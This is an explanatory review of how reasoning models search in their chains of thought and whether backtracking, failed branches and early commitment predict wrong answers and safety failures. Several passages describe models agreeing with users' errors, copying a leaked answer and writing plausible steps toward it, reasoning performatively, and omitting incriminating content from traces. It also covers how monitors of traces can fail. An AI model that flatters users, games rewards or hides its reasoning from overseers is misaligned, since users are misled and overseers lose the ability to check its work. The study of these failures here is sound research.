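# Search Strategy in Reasoning Traces and What It Predicts About Model Safety

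## Reasoning traces, search and the safety failures in question

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. This text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, can run from a few lines to tens of thousands of words. Much of it resembles a search for a solution, in which the model tries an idea, checks it and moves on to another. The model may settle on an answer in the opening lines, backtrack, or compare several possibilities. Researchers have begun to measure these patterns and to ask whether they are associated with particular failures, such as agreeing with a user's mistake or exploiting a flaw in a test. If they are, developers could watch for the patterns, or perhaps train models to search differently.

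OpenAI brought reasoning models to a wide public with o1 in September 2024. According to its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), training had taught the model skills such as correcting its own mistakes and trying another approach when the current one fails. OpenAI hid the raw traces from users and showed them a summary. This is one reason most research on the subject uses open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Outside researchers need the full text of a trace and often the model's activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes each word.

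### Training on the final answer

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes in detail how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained such a model. The company trained a first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, which scores the final result but not the quality of the reasoning. The model receives a problem and a template that asks for reasoning and then an answer, and it writes 16 attempts. A program compares each final answer with the known solution, or runs tests if the task is to write code. It gives one reward for success and another for keeping to the format.

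The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then grades each attempt against the others. An attempt with reward *r* gets the advantage

*A* = (*r* − the group's mean reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and all 16 keep to the format. Each right attempt then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the words of the right attempts more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. If a remark such as "wait, check the units" tends to come before correct answers, it therefore becomes more common, even though nobody told the model to write it.

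DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer under this training and came to include more reflection and more alternative solutions. Partway through an equation with nested square roots, one intermediate version wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again from the original equation. *Re²* (2026) reports similar growth under a related algorithm, with more self-reflection, error correction and switching between strategies. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that the GRPO objective divides by the length of each response, so a long wrong answer incurs a smaller penalty per word than a short one. This may explain some of the growth, so length alone is a poor measure of search.

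An outcome reward also doesn't depend on how the model found its answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that this kind of reward favours guessing and checking, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a derivation. Process supervision, which scores the steps as well, is the natural alternative.

### One question, three traces

The three invented traces below address the following question. A train travels to the coast at 30 km/h and returns along the same track at 60 km/h; what is its average speed over the whole journey? The answer is 40 km/h, because the train spends twice as long at the lower speed.

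> **In one line.** "The speeds are 30 and 60. Their average is 45. The answer is 45 km/h."

> **With backtracking.** "The average of 30 and 60 is 45. Wait, the train spends longer at the lower speed. If the track is 60 km long, the train takes two hours out and one hour back. That makes 120 km in three hours, so the answer is 40 km/h."

> A trace with parallel weighing might read, "The answer is 45 km/h if the train spends equal time at each speed, and 40 km/h if it covers equal distances. The track is the same both ways, so the distances are equal and the answer is 40 km/h."

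Search shape is the way a trace moves among candidate answers or approaches. A branch is a run of steps that pursues one of them. The one-line trace has a single branch. Backtracking means abandoning or revising an earlier step and continuing from before it. Here, the simple average becomes a failed branch. Parallel weighing means keeping two or more hypotheses open and comparing them before choosing.

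The traces also differ in their commitment point, the earliest point after which the model's favoured answer no longer changes. In the one-line trace, this comes almost immediately. Early commitment is premature only if later evidence should have changed the answer. A model that recalled the formula for equal distances, 2 × 30 × 60 / (30 + 60) = 40, would write an equally straight trace and be right.

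*Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) formalizes the comparison with search. It defines a problem by a set of states, a rule for which state can follow which, a starting state and a set of goal states. A state represents what the model has derived so far and what it could derive next, and a trace is a sequence of states. A dead end is a non-goal state that leads directly to no new states, so the solver has to backtrack. A systematic search makes only permitted moves, reaches a goal and contains no unnecessary steps. The departures from this ideal that the paper lists include "procedure omission", in which the model stops early or skips a region it needed to cover.

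For a language model, much of the difficulty is recognising when it has reached the goal. A route-finding program can check whether it has arrived, but a model usually has to judge from its own working whether 45 is the answer or only a candidate. The arithmetic in the one-line trace is correct, and the error is accepting the result without checking whether it answers the question.

The comparison has limits. A model writes one word after another, so even parallel weighing appears as serial text. Tree-of-thoughts methods instead use an outside procedure to keep several partial traces open. Search also does not require words. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studies a model that deliberates entirely in its activations. When asked how to classify starfish, the model leans towards "fish" and then moves to "echinoderm" without writing any reasoning.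 When a model does write out its reasoning, the text may lag behind a choice already present in the activations. Text that reads as deliberation when the answer is already settled is called performative reasoning. Traces can also omit information. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that this model is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought.

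### The failures

A model is sycophantic, in the factual sense, when it agrees with a user's wrong suggestion despite being able to answer correctly without it. To rule out ignorance, Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, asks a model each question ten times with no suggestion and keeps only the questions it gets right more than half the time. In one example, a user mentions that a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village, then asks which events are typical of tectonic plate boundaries and proposes tidal waves and sedimentation. The model at first favours the correct option, earthquakes and volcanoes, but in its fifth sentence it brings up the tsunami and leans towards the user's option.

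This can be seen as poor search, since the model follows the user's suggestion without testing it. Duszenko describes one recurrent pattern as treating the suggestion as a constraint instead of a hypothesis. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues instead that models ought to revise their answers when they receive good information, and that sycophancy occurs when they give a user's bare assertion more weight than its evidence warrants. If that is right, a wider search would not correct the weighting, and a model could compare 45 with 40 at length and still choose 45 because the user had proposed it.

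Reward hacking means earning reward through a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. It is narrower than specification gaming, which *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) defines as satisfying the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) describe reward hacking as a gap between the reward used in training and the true reward the designers intended. In one of their set-ups, the prompt contains the correct answer disguised as the problem's ID number. A model can copy the number and write plausible steps leading to it.

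Wang and colleagues assume that exploiting a loophole is often easier than solving the task. If so, a model that takes the first route to a reward would stop at the loophole. But some loopholes are hard to find, and a thorough search may turn up more of them. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collect 26 anecdotes of surprising machine behaviour in *AI Finds A Way* and argue that the same optimisation produces both real discoveries and exploits. Good search could therefore make reward hacking worse.

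Overconfidence is a failure of calibration, the agreement between the confidence a model states and how often it is right. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, ask models to choose among ten levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain", the last meaning a probability of 0.9 to 1. A model that picks "almost certain" for a hundred questions and gets 70 of them right is overconfident. No single answer can show overconfidence, since even a well-calibrated model is sometimes sure and wrong. Overconfidence is linked to search because an alternative answer has to appear in the trace before it can raise doubt, so a model that has considered only one answer has found nothing to lower its confidence in it.

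A model that complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one may have settled on its first interpretation of what the user wants.

### Three ways of looking inside a trace

Forced answering cuts a trace off partway and makes the model answer at once. The method goes back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), where it is called early answering. The researchers removed the whole trace, then kept one sentence, then two, and so on, and counted how often the model gave the same answer as it did with the full trace. They were looking for post-hoc reasoning, which a model produces after its conclusion is fixed. In the backtracking trace about the train, the model will probably answer 45 if the trace is cut after the first sentence and 40 if it is cut just before the last. Plotting the share of forced answers that match a reference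 answer at each point in the trace gives a confidence trajectory. The reference may be the correct answer or the model's own final answer, and these measure different things when the final answer is wrong.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. Researchers record the activations for many traces, label each trace with, say, its final answer, and train the classifier to predict the label. On a new trace about the train, a probe might put the chance of a final answer of 40 at 80 per cent while the model is still writing about 45. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses probes that combine activations from the whole trace so far, because the activations at any single word may not reveal the answer. Unlike forced answering, a probe does not interrupt the model, but it cannot show whether the model uses the information it detects.

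Resampling generates many continuations from the same point and records where they end. Because the model can keep reasoning, the method shows where a trace is likely to lead, whereas forced answering shows what the model would answer if it had to stop. Duszenko generates 20 continuations from before and after each sentence, and counts a sentence as an anchor if it changes the share of correct endings by at least 50 percentage points. This takes a lot of computation, since every sentence needs its own batch of continuations.

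Invented figures for the backtracking trace show how forced answering and resampling can diverge.

| Last sentence kept | Forced answers of 40 | Continuations ending in 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None (question only) | 2 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| "The average of 30 and 60 is 45." | 1 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| "Wait, the train spends longer at the lower speed." | 7 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| "If the track is 60 km long, it takes two hours out and one hour back." | 17 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
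| "That makes 120 km in three hours." | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Forced answering places the commitment point after the sentence about the 60 km track, where 40 first becomes the favoured answer. Resampling identifies the previous sentence, "Wait", as an anchor because it raises the share of correct endings from 40 to 95 per cent. However, a model forced to answer right after "Wait" would still mostly choose 45.

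### Three claims to keep apart

The weakest claim is that search shape predicts correctness, meaning that traces of some shapes end in right answers more often than others. A fair test compares traces on the same question or on equally difficult questions, because hard questions may cause both more backtracking and more errors. A comparison that ignored difficulty would then make backtracking look like the cause of the errors.

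Even if a trace's shape predicts wrong answers, it may not predict safety failures. Most wrong answers have nothing to do with sycophancy, and a model that cheats by copying a leaked answer key gets the right answer. A model might also work out 40, write "Wait, the user thinks it is 45", and go back to find a justification for 45. That trace has the same shape as one where the model goes back to correct a mistake.

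The strongest claim is that the shape of a model's search causes the failure, so changing the search would change how often the model fails. A correlation cannot establish this. A user's hint may cause both the early commitment and the wrong answer, and a model may have settled on its answer before the trace begins. To test the claim, researchers have to keep the question and the hint fixed, change the search (for instance, by making the model consider an alternative), and count the failures again. A monitor that only raises an alarm can work without a causal link, but training a model to search differently to make it safer requires one.

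## Branches and backtracking as signs of a right or wrong answer

The claim about correctness is the easiest of the three to test, because mathematics and science benchmarks come with answer keys. Measuring the shape of a search is harder, because a trace is one continuous text. To find its branches, someone has to divide it into steps and work out which step builds on which. Researchers mostly use a second language model for this, so their results depend partly on how accurately that model does it.

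### Turning a trace into a graph

*What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces LCoT2Tree, a tool that turns a reasoning trace into a tree. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, first condenses the trace into a numbered outline. The tool then splits the full text wherever a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively" signals a change of direction. DeepSeek-V3 matches each piece to the outline and labels it as a continuation of the previous piece, an exploration, a backtrack or a verification. The tool places a piece below the previous one if it moves to a later point in the outline, and starts a new branch higher up the tree if it returns to an earlier point.

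Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, use a shorter recipe. They ask Claude 3.7 Sonnet to draw the trace as a diagram with one node per step. A link between two nodes means that the later step uses information from the earlier one. A new attempt attaches to the step it set out from, even if a dead end comes between them in the text. Claude also colours each node as a successful step or a failed attempt, which gives the failed-step fraction:

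failed-step fraction = number of failed steps / number of all steps.

The review ratio can be calculated without the diagram. Another model, Llama 4 Maverick, labels each chunk of the trace "progress" if later steps rely on what it produces, or "review" if it only checks, restates or undoes earlier material. The ratio is the share of the trace's characters in review chunks.

The trace below and its lengths are invented. The question is how many ways five people can sit in a row if Ann and Bo must not sit next to each other.

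| Step | Content | Builds on | Label | Abandoned | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Statement of the problem | – | Progress | No | 80 |
| 2 | Plan: split by how many people sit between Ann and Bo | 1 | Progress | Yes | 90 |
| 3 | One person between: 3 × 2 × 6 = 36 | 2 | Progress | Yes | 110 |
| 4 | Check that 36 includes both orders of Ann and Bo | 3 | Review | Yes | 120 |
| 5 | Two people between: 2 × 2 × 6 = 24 | 2 | Progress | Yes | 70 |
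| 6 | "Alternatively, count everything and subtract" | 1 | Progress | No | 70 |
| 7 | All arrangements: 5! = 120 | 6 | Progress | No | 50 |
| 8 | Ann and Bo together: 2 × 4! = 48 | 6 | Progress | No | 90 |
| 9 | 120 − 48 = 72 | 7, 8 | Progress | No | 40 |
| 10 | Test of the same method on three people | 9 | Review | No | 180 |
| 11 | Restatement of what 72 counts | 9 | Review | No | 60 |
| 12 | Final answer: 72 | 9 | Progress | No | 40 |

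Steps 2 to 5 form an abandoned branch, so the failed-step fraction is 4/12, or 0.33. The review steps are only a quarter of the steps but contain 120 + 180 + 60 = 360 of the 1,000 characters, so the review ratio is 0.36.

The abandoned branch contains no errors. The case with three people between Ann and Bo would have added 12 to the 36 and 24, again giving a total of 72. "Failed" here means only that the model abandoned the branch. Conversely, a model that did not account for Ann and Bo swapping places would get 24 in step 8 and answer 96. If it never corrected the mistake, its trace could have a failed-step fraction of zero. Feng and colleagues point out that a trace can end in a wrong answer with every step marked successful.

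A reasoning step can draw on more than one earlier step, as when step 9 uses both step 7 and step 8. A tree cannot show this because each node has only one parent, so *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general graph, called CoT2Graph. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, classifies every pair of steps by whether the later one follows from the earlier one, repeats it, comments on it or is unrelated to it. The method then merges steps that repeat each other.

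A tree or graph of this kind doesn't fully record the order in which the model moved around it. *ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds that order as a sequence of jumps, each of which is a calculation, a verification or a backtrack. From the jumps, it calculates the distance between successive attempts at a solution by counting the links between them. Two four-step solutions are two links apart if they differ only in the last step, and eight links apart if they diverge from the start, which is a much bigger change of approach.

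These labels contain errors. Llama 4 Maverick agreed with Feng and colleagues about 90 per cent of the time on 30 traces they labelled by hand, and most of its mistakes were labelling review as progress. They also report that every diagram used to calculate the failed-step fraction compiled, but this shows only that the syntax was valid, not that the right steps were coloured as failed. Zeng and colleagues inspected diagrams of competition mathematics by hand and judged about 80 per cent correct at the first attempt.

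### Sixteen attempts at the same question

Differences in question difficulty can distort the comparison. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly in 15 of 16 attempts, with an average failed-step fraction of 0.1, and a hard question correctly in 4 of 16, with an average of 0.4. If a researcher pools the 32 traces, abandoned steps will look like a sign of error even if the right and wrong attempts at each question have the same average fraction.

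Feng and colleagues therefore compare each trace only with other attempts by the same model at the same question. For attempt *j* at question *i*, let *x* be the measure of interest, and let *y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They subtract the averages for that question,

*x*′ᵢⱼ = *x*ᵢⱼ − x̄ᵢ and *y*′ᵢⱼ = *y*ᵢⱼ − ȳᵢ,

and correlate *x*′ with *y*′ across all the traces. On the hard question above, a right answer with a failed-step fraction of 0.3 becomes *x*′ = −0.1 and *y*′ = 0.75. Questions that a model always or never gets right drop out, because they contain no difference to explain.

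The study covers ten models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 mini are proprietary. The other eight have open weights: DeepSeek-R1 and two smaller models distilled from it, three Qwen3 models with 8 to 235 billion parameters, and OpenAI's gpt-oss in its 20- and 120-billion-parameter versions. Each model attempted 300 problems from American mathematics competitions, 50 from each of six difficulty levels, and the 198 graduate-level science questions of the GPQA-Diamond benchmark. It made 16 attempts at each problem, which gave 4,800 mathematics traces and about 3,200 science traces per model.

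Among traces for the same question, shorter ones and those with a lower review ratio were more often right in most of the models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception in mathematics, where more review went with more correct answers. The failed-step fraction was the most consistent of the three measures. In all ten models and on both sets of questions, traces with a smaller share of abandoned steps were more often right, and the relationship was statistically significant every time. A regression that gives each question its own baseline produced the same result.

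In mathematics, the relationships were most reliable on harder problems. On easier ones, some of the DeepSeek models occasionally did better with longer traces and more review. The depth of the first failed step in the graph made little or no difference, so the amount of abandoned work seems to matter more than where it begins.

This is good evidence that search shape predicts correctness, and question difficulty cannot explain the relationship. But attempts at the same question still differ in other ways. A model that misreads the problem early will probably abandon several approaches and end up wrong. The misreading would then have caused both the abandoned branches and the wrong answer, so the branches would predict the wrong answer without having contributed to it.

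### Picking traces and cutting them

To test whether the correlation was causal, Feng and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, each model made 64 attempts at each GPQA-Diamond question and each of the 30 problems of the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students. They then kept the attempt with the lowest failed-step fraction for each question. Compared with picking an attempt at random, this improved every model's accuracy on both benchmarks, by roughly 5 to 13 per cent on AIME. Picking the shortest attempt or the one with the lowest review ratio usually helped less.

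This is better read as a second test of prediction, though the researchers describe it as causal evidence. All 64 traces are complete before anyone chooses among them, so the choice changes nothing in the traces. A doctor who picks out the patients without a fever will have picked healthier patients, whether or not fever does any harm. The method is still useful in practice because it needs no answer key and works with a labelling model that is weaker at mathematics than the models it labels. But when the researchers repeated the exercise on competition problems from the older collection, picking the Qwen trace with the least text or the least review reduced accuracy to zero. They suspect that those problems were in Qwen's training data.

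In the other experiment, the researchers edited 80 traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from gpt-oss-120b, all of which had ended in a wrong answer. They located the first and last failed branches in each trace. For each branch, they cut the trace off where the branch ended and let the model continue eight times. They then did the same with the branch deleted, and again with a short summary in its place. The table gives the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer.

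| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first | 20.9 | 29.4 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, last | 9.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b, first | 28.1 | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b, last | 16.5 | 27.3 | 25.2 |

Deleting a failed branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 percentage points. Feng and colleagues conclude that a failed branch biases what the model writes next, even after the model has backtracked. The results with summaries offer some support for this. DeepSeek-R1 did almost as well with a summary of the failed branch as with the branch deleted, so the damage seems to come from the long text of the failed attempt and not from the information that it failed. For gpt-oss-120b at the first failed branch, though, the summary recovered little of the gain from deletion.

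The experiment deleted failed branches only from traces that ended wrong, which weakens the conclusion. Suppose that at some early point in a trace the model has a 30 per cent chance of reaching the right answer. If the trace goes on to fail, the next thousand words will probably have lowered that chance, whatever they contain, and deleting them restores it. Deleting any stretch of a trace that ended wrong might therefore help, but the researchers did not test this by deleting equally long stretches of successful steps. They also did not delete failed branches from traces that ended right, where a dead end may have given the model information it needed. The results are consistent with failed branches doing harm, but they do not show how much of the gain comes from removing a failure and how much from returning the model to an earlier point.

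### Repair and instability

The failed-step fraction doesn't distinguish a quick correction near the start of a trace from a collapse near the end. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, try to separate the two. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, attempt 60 AIME problems 100 times each, which produced 6,000 traces. They treated each line of a trace as a segment and used the same model, with its reasoning mode switched off, to score how strongly each segment reconsidered earlier work. Segments that scored above a chosen threshold counted as backtracks, and backtracks that began within 500 words of each other belonged to the same burst.

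In one of these traces, the model derives an equation that seems to have no solution and notes that this contradicts a theorem. It writes "Wait, wait, maybe my error is in the initial steps" but then attributes the error to its algebra instead. Four segments in a row score as backtracks and form a burst. The trace ends with the answer 134, but the correct answer is 110.

The table compares right and wrong traces on the 2024 problems, using the study's moderate thresholds for what counts as a backtrack.

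| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 5,752 | 14,898 |
| Median position of the first backtrack, in words | about 2,000 | about 3,000 |
| Chance that a segment in the last twentieth of the trace is a backtrack | 4–5% | 21–25% |
| Average number of bursts with at least two backtracks | 1.8–1.9 | 4.7–4.8 |

Nearly every trace backtracks at least once, including more than nine in ten of those that reach a correct answer, so whether a trace backtracks is almost no help in predicting whether its answer is correct. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi conclude that isolated backtracks early in a trace are compatible with a correct answer, but that clusters of them late in a trace are a sign of a wrong one.

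The evidence that wrong traces have clusters of backtracks near the end is stronger than the evidence that right traces backtrack early. Right traces do reach their first backtrack after fewer words, but they are also much shorter, which limits how late a first backtrack can come. Relative to the median lengths in the table, the first backtrack comes about 35 per cent of the way through a right trace and 20 per cent of the way through a wrong one, so it comes proportionally later in right traces. Length does not explain the late clusters, because the researchers also divided every trace into 20 equal parts and still found far more backtracking near the end of the wrong ones.

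Hard questions could still account for both the wrong answers and the late reversals, because the main comparisons pool all the questions from a year. Wrong traces were also longer and had more bursts in 11 other model-benchmark pairings, but those comparisons pool questions too. The pattern was weakest on GPQA-Diamond, where Qwen3-8B averaged 0.77 bursts in right traces and 1.05 in wrong ones.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also tested whether backtracking could serve as an early warning. At fixed points in a trace, a classifier used the backtracks so far to decide whether to stop the model. After 2,000 words, it stopped 22 per cent of the traces on the 2024 problems, and 73.5 per cent of the remaining traces were right. Without stopping, the figure was 73.2 per cent, so the traces it stopped were about as likely to succeed as the ones it let run. At 12,000 words, the accuracy of the remaining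 traces rose to 79.4 per cent. The warning therefore became useful only when most of the successful traces had already finished, and simply discarding every trace longer than 12,000 words did slightly better, at 80.6 per cent. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi stress that their method beats much shorter word limits. It does, but those limits also do worse than no limit.

### Beyond mathematics

Mathematics may be a special case, since a sound derivation often needs no detours. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani et al., 2026) studies abductive reasoning, the search for the best explanation of incomplete evidence, as in medical diagnosis or a detective story. It tests eight language models on 27 datasets. For the tasks that supply all the evidence at the start, another model, gpt-oss-120b, divided the written reasoning into steps and judged each one. A step counts as backtracking only if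 the tested model recognises an error or contradiction in its own reasoning and changes direction.

Around the middle of a trace, backtracking, expressions of uncertainty and new hypotheses were all more common when the final answer was wrong. The researchers conclude that revisiting earlier reasoning at this stage more often accompanies a wrong answer than a successful correction. They compared traces within each dataset, not within each question, so harder questions may again explain part of the difference. They also checked only samples of the judge's output and did not measure how often the judge was right.

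Unresolved contradictions were an earlier warning sign in the same data. Wrong traces contained more of them from the first steps. In one mystery about a stolen book, GPT-5.6-Luna names a boy called Rusty as the culprit in its first sentence and interprets all the later evidence on that assumption. The culprit is Uncle Ezra, but the model never reconsiders, so the trace would score very well on a measure that treats abandoned branches as a sign of error.

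Another task in the collection suggests that models may rarely change course when they should. The model receives evidence about a cyberattack in four to six instalments and guesses after each one which group was responsible. Models named the same group every time in 78.5 per cent of 400 episodes, and moved from a wrong first guess to a right final one in only seven. The smallest model, Qwen-3.5-2B, changed its guess in 48 per cent of its episodes but never found the right group. The models ran with their own reasoning switched off or minimised, so the task measures revision between answers. Its results still add a caution to those from mathematics, because a model that does not go back may have been right from the start or may be failing to correct a mistake.

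Too little branching inside a trace can also be a bad sign. Jiang and colleagues looked for the parts of a tree that led a classifier to predict a wrong answer. In some trees, many explorations or checks crowded around a single step. Others went almost straight from an early step to a much later one, or skipped the steps between. A measure that always treats less branching as better would flag only the crowded trees.

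The right amount of exploration also depends on the task. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24, and usually has to try many combinations. Zeng and colleagues had two open-weight models attempt each puzzle three times and kept the attempt with the largest jumps between candidate solutions. Accuracy was 82 per cent for QwQ-32B and 84 per cent for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, compared with 76 and 77 per cent when they chose the answer by majority vote across the three attempts. On the competition mathematics of the MATH-500 benchmark, jump distance contributed little to predicting a right answer. The best predictor by far was the share of a model's candidate solutions that were correct, but calculating that share requires the answer key and comes close to measuring accuracy itself.

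### How much the graph adds to a word count

Wrong traces are usually longer, and counting words takes much less work than drawing a trace as a tree. Jiang and colleagues compared length and trees as predictors on five models and four benchmarks, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so that guessing would score 50 per cent. Using length alone, they could classify 67 to 72 per cent of the answers correctly as right or wrong, depending on the model. A neural network trained on the trees scored 71 to 77 per cent. The trees helped most on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, and hardly at all on programming problems, where length already worked well.

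Some of this gain may come from recognising the kind of question. A classifier using the same trees could tell mathematics traces from science traces 84 per cent of the time, while one using only length did no better than chance. If a model is weaker at organic chemistry than at physics, a classifier could guess the topic from the tree's shape, then use the topic to guess whether the answer is right.

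Banfi and colleagues make a more detailed comparison using 545 GPQA traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Their classifiers predict whether a trace's final answer is right without using the text of its steps.

| What the classifier receives | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Graph size, density and links per step (random forest) | 58.3 |
| Graph size, density and links per step (logistic regression) | 60.5 |
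| Length only | 65.9 |
| LCoT2Tree | 68.2 |
| CoT2Graph, with the full graph | 70.5 |

The simple graph statistics did worse than length alone. Only a neural network that processed the whole graph, including the type of each link, did clearly better than length. Its lead of 4.6 points is modest given that the standard deviations across test runs were 2.3 to 4.5 points. The simple statistics did not include the share of abandoned steps, so the result does not contradict Feng and colleagues. But it does show that counting a graph's features does not always provide more information than length.

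A further test by Banfi and colleagues is more favourable to structure. It compares attempts at the same question, so differences in question difficulty cannot explain the result. The 7-billion-parameter model made five attempts at each of 600 MMLU-Pro questions, with an average accuracy of 43.2 per cent. Choosing the attempt that CoT2Graph rated highest raised accuracy to 54.5 per cent, at least 2.9 points better than any other single method they tried, including choosing by length.

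The graphs contained very little information about which steps were false. A version of the classifier trained to find false steps recognised only 7 to 8 per cent of those that a judge model had marked as containing an error. Links between steps can show that an argument doubles back or that a conclusion rests on many earlier threads, but not that a formula is wrong.

### From open models to hidden traces

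The failed-step fraction predicted correctness in models with 7 billion parameters, in models with more than 200 billion, and in the two proprietary models. This is some reason to expect a similar relationship in stronger systems. However, all ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and Jiang and colleagues expect structural analysis to become less useful as models learn to write better-organised traces.

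Search habits also differ between models. On the same mathematics problems, Jiang and colleagues' classifier could distinguish DeepSeek traces from Grok traces 93 per cent of the time from their trees alone. Feng and colleagues found no relationship between a model's average length or review ratio and its accuracy that held across models, so they analysed each model separately. A threshold that suits one model could therefore raise constant alarms on another, or none. A monitor based on search shape would need recalibrating for each new model.

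In *AbductionBench*, Salimi and colleagues found backtracking in only one of 684 traces from GPT-5.6-Luna. The model was often wrong, but a monitor that looked for late bursts would have had almost nothing to detect. The prompt asked the model to explain its reasoning, so it may have written a cleaned-up account for the reader. Because OpenAI hides the raw traces, outsiders cannot easily tell whether such a model seldom backtracks or only omits the backtracking from the text they see.

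Measurement is even harder from a summary of the reasoning. If the summary keeps the successful argument and drops the dead ends, the failed-step fraction falls towards zero however many failed steps the model took. A developer with access to the raw text can measure how much work the model abandoned, but an outside researcher with only the summary would get a result that depends on how it was edited.

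## Early commitment to an answer

A trace with a single branch may come from a model that worked its way to an answer or from one that had the answer before it started writing. A graph of the written steps looks the same in both cases. To find out when a model settles on an answer, researchers need evidence beyond the text, and their methods sometimes give different results for the same trace.

### Written, forced and encoded answers

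A model commits to an answer in writing when its text first makes the answer clear. It may have settled on that answer earlier, in the sense that it would have given the same answer if its reasoning had been cut short, or that a probe could have read the answer from its activations.

A model may discuss all four options of a multiple-choice question before it names one, even if it would have named the same one when forced to answer at the start. Forced answers can also lag behind what probes can predict from the model's activations. In small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, Boppana and colleagues found that probes predicted the final answer more accurately as the trace went on, while the accuracy of forced answers stayed flat. One possible reason is that a sudden demand for an answer puts the model in an unfamiliar situation.

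A probe may also find information that the model does not use in the way the probe suggests. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) trained probes to read the carried digits from Olmo-3-7B-Instruct's activations while the model added long numbers. Dalton then replaced some of those activations with ones from a sum that had the opposite carry. In 64 test pairs, the model never gave the answer that the new carry implied. However, the model may use what probes find about its final answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that probes could read the final answer before the trace began, and that pushing the activations in the direction the probe had found could change that answer.

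### Defining the commitment point

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, force an answer after every sentence of a trace. Call the answers *A*₀, *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ, where *A*₀ comes before any reasoning and *A*ₙ after all of it. The commitment point is

*c* = the smallest *i* for which *A*ⱼ = *A*ₙ at every *j* ≥ *i*.

Commitment is defined relative to the model's own final answer, so a model can commit to a wrong answer as well as a right one. The definition can be applied only once the trace is complete, because the answer might change again before then.

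A single brief reversal can shift the commitment point substantially. Suppose the forced answers to the question about the train's average speed are 45, 45, 45, 40, 40, 40, 40, 45, 40, 40. The formula puts the commitment point at the ninth answer, just after the lone 45. Datta and colleagues smooth such sequences by accepting a new answer only once it has held for several sentences in a row. If they required three, 40 would count from the sixth answer onwards and the lone 45 would be ignored. Such brief flips are common. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, made about two per trace on multiple-choice questions and more than three in mathematics.

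The formula also ignores how strongly the model favours an answer. A model that starts out giving option B a 30 per cent chance and option C 28 per cent, and ends up certain of B, would count as committed from the start. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, therefore add a margin. For a yes-or-no question, they calculate

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

after each token, which is a word or part of a word. The model commits at the first token where it favours its eventual answer, δ is at least 2 in size (a probability of about 0.88), and the favoured answer does not change again before the text reveals the verdict.

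Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct whether the sum of four numbers was even and told it to put the verdict on the last line. The verdict came after 43 tokens on average, and the model committed to an answer about 17 tokens before that. When they asked whether one sum was larger than another, the verdict came after 37 tokens, and the model committed about 31 tokens before that. It got every even-or-odd question right but only 84 per cent of the comparisons, and eight of its wrong answers met the full definition of commitment.

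### How much text comes afterwards

The table gives the percentage of traces in which Datta and colleagues' forced answers never changed, from the bare question to the end.

| Task | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | gpt-oss-20b (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.6 | 67.9 | 56.1 |
| Mathematics with a numeric answer | 19.4 | 31.2 | 9.9 |
| Writing a search query | 53.5 | 60.1 | 74.7 |
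| Choosing a tool | 97.7 | 99.0 | 87.3 |

The models rarely needed their reasoning to choose a tool, but in mathematics most answers changed at least once. Even on three harder benchmarks, including the expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam, 32 to 67 per cent of the reasoning came after the answer last changed.

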